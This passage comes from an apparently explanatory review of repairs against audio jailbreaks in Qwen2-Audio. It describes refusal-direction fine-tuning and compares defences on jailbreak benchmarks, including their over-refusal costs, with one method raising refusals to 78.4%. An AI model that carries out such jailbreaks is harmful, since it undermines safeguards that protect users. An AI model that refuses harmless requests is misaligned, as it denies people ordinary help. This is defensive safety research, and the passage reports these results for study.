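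For their own repair, Yang and colleagues fine-tune the model. They measure how the final layer's activation differs between harmless recordings and harmful ones that come with an instruction to refuse. They keep the parts of this difference that most increase the score of "I", the usual first word of a refusal. Training then moves the activations for harmful recordings along the resulting direction and those for harmless recordings the opposite way, while penalizing large changes to the weights.

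In Qwen2-Audio, this lowered unsafe answers to harmful recordings from 28.1% to 5.9%, while over-refusal rose only from 1.3% to 2.1%. Training left the audio encoder unchanged, so the encoder's output must already have contained enough information to distinguish most of these requests from harmless ones. The result does not show which layers of the backbone were at fault, because training could have produced the target final activation by changing any of them.

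### The same repairs in another group's tests

Liao and colleagues compared these methods with AEGIS on Qwen2-Audio, using three sets of audio jailbreaks. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers and the percentage-point change in over-refusal on a spoken version of XSTest. AEGIS was not trained on the benchmark being tested.

| Method | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Over-refusal |
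|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | – |
| Yang and colleagues | 11.6 | 26.3 | 38.7 | +11.3 |
| OmniSteer | 12.2 | 17.0 | 43.0 | +0.8 |
| SARSteer | 4.4 | 6.1 | 26.9 | +41.6 |
| Transcription first | 12.2 | 31.1 | 3.2 | +1.4 |
| AEGIS | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 |

SARSteer makes the model safer on all three benchmarks, but over-refusal rises from 36.8% to 78.4%. Much of its effect on these inputs looks like a general increase in refusals. OmniSteer changes almost nothing, despite its large effect in the original study. Yang and colleagues' method increases unsafe answers on JALMBench, though they designed it for plain harmful questions and warn that jailbreaks may still succeed.

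These results come from the developers of a rival method, who retrained the other repairs on their own data and may not have found the best settings for them. OmniSteer's original tests were on models that accept images and video as well as sound. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well each repair can work, but it shows that success on one model and set of inputs may not carry over to another.

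Transcribing the speech before giving it to the model bypasses its audio encoder and connector. This cut unsafe answers from 42.5% to 3.2% on SACRED-Bench, whose recordings contain conversations between several speakers, but nearly doubled them on JALMBench. The drop on SACRED-Bench could mean that the backbone refuses these requests when it receives them as text, which would point to a fault in how it receives or uses the audio. But the transcription may also have lost the harmful part of the conversation. Checking whether the transcripts still contain the requests would distinguish these explanations.
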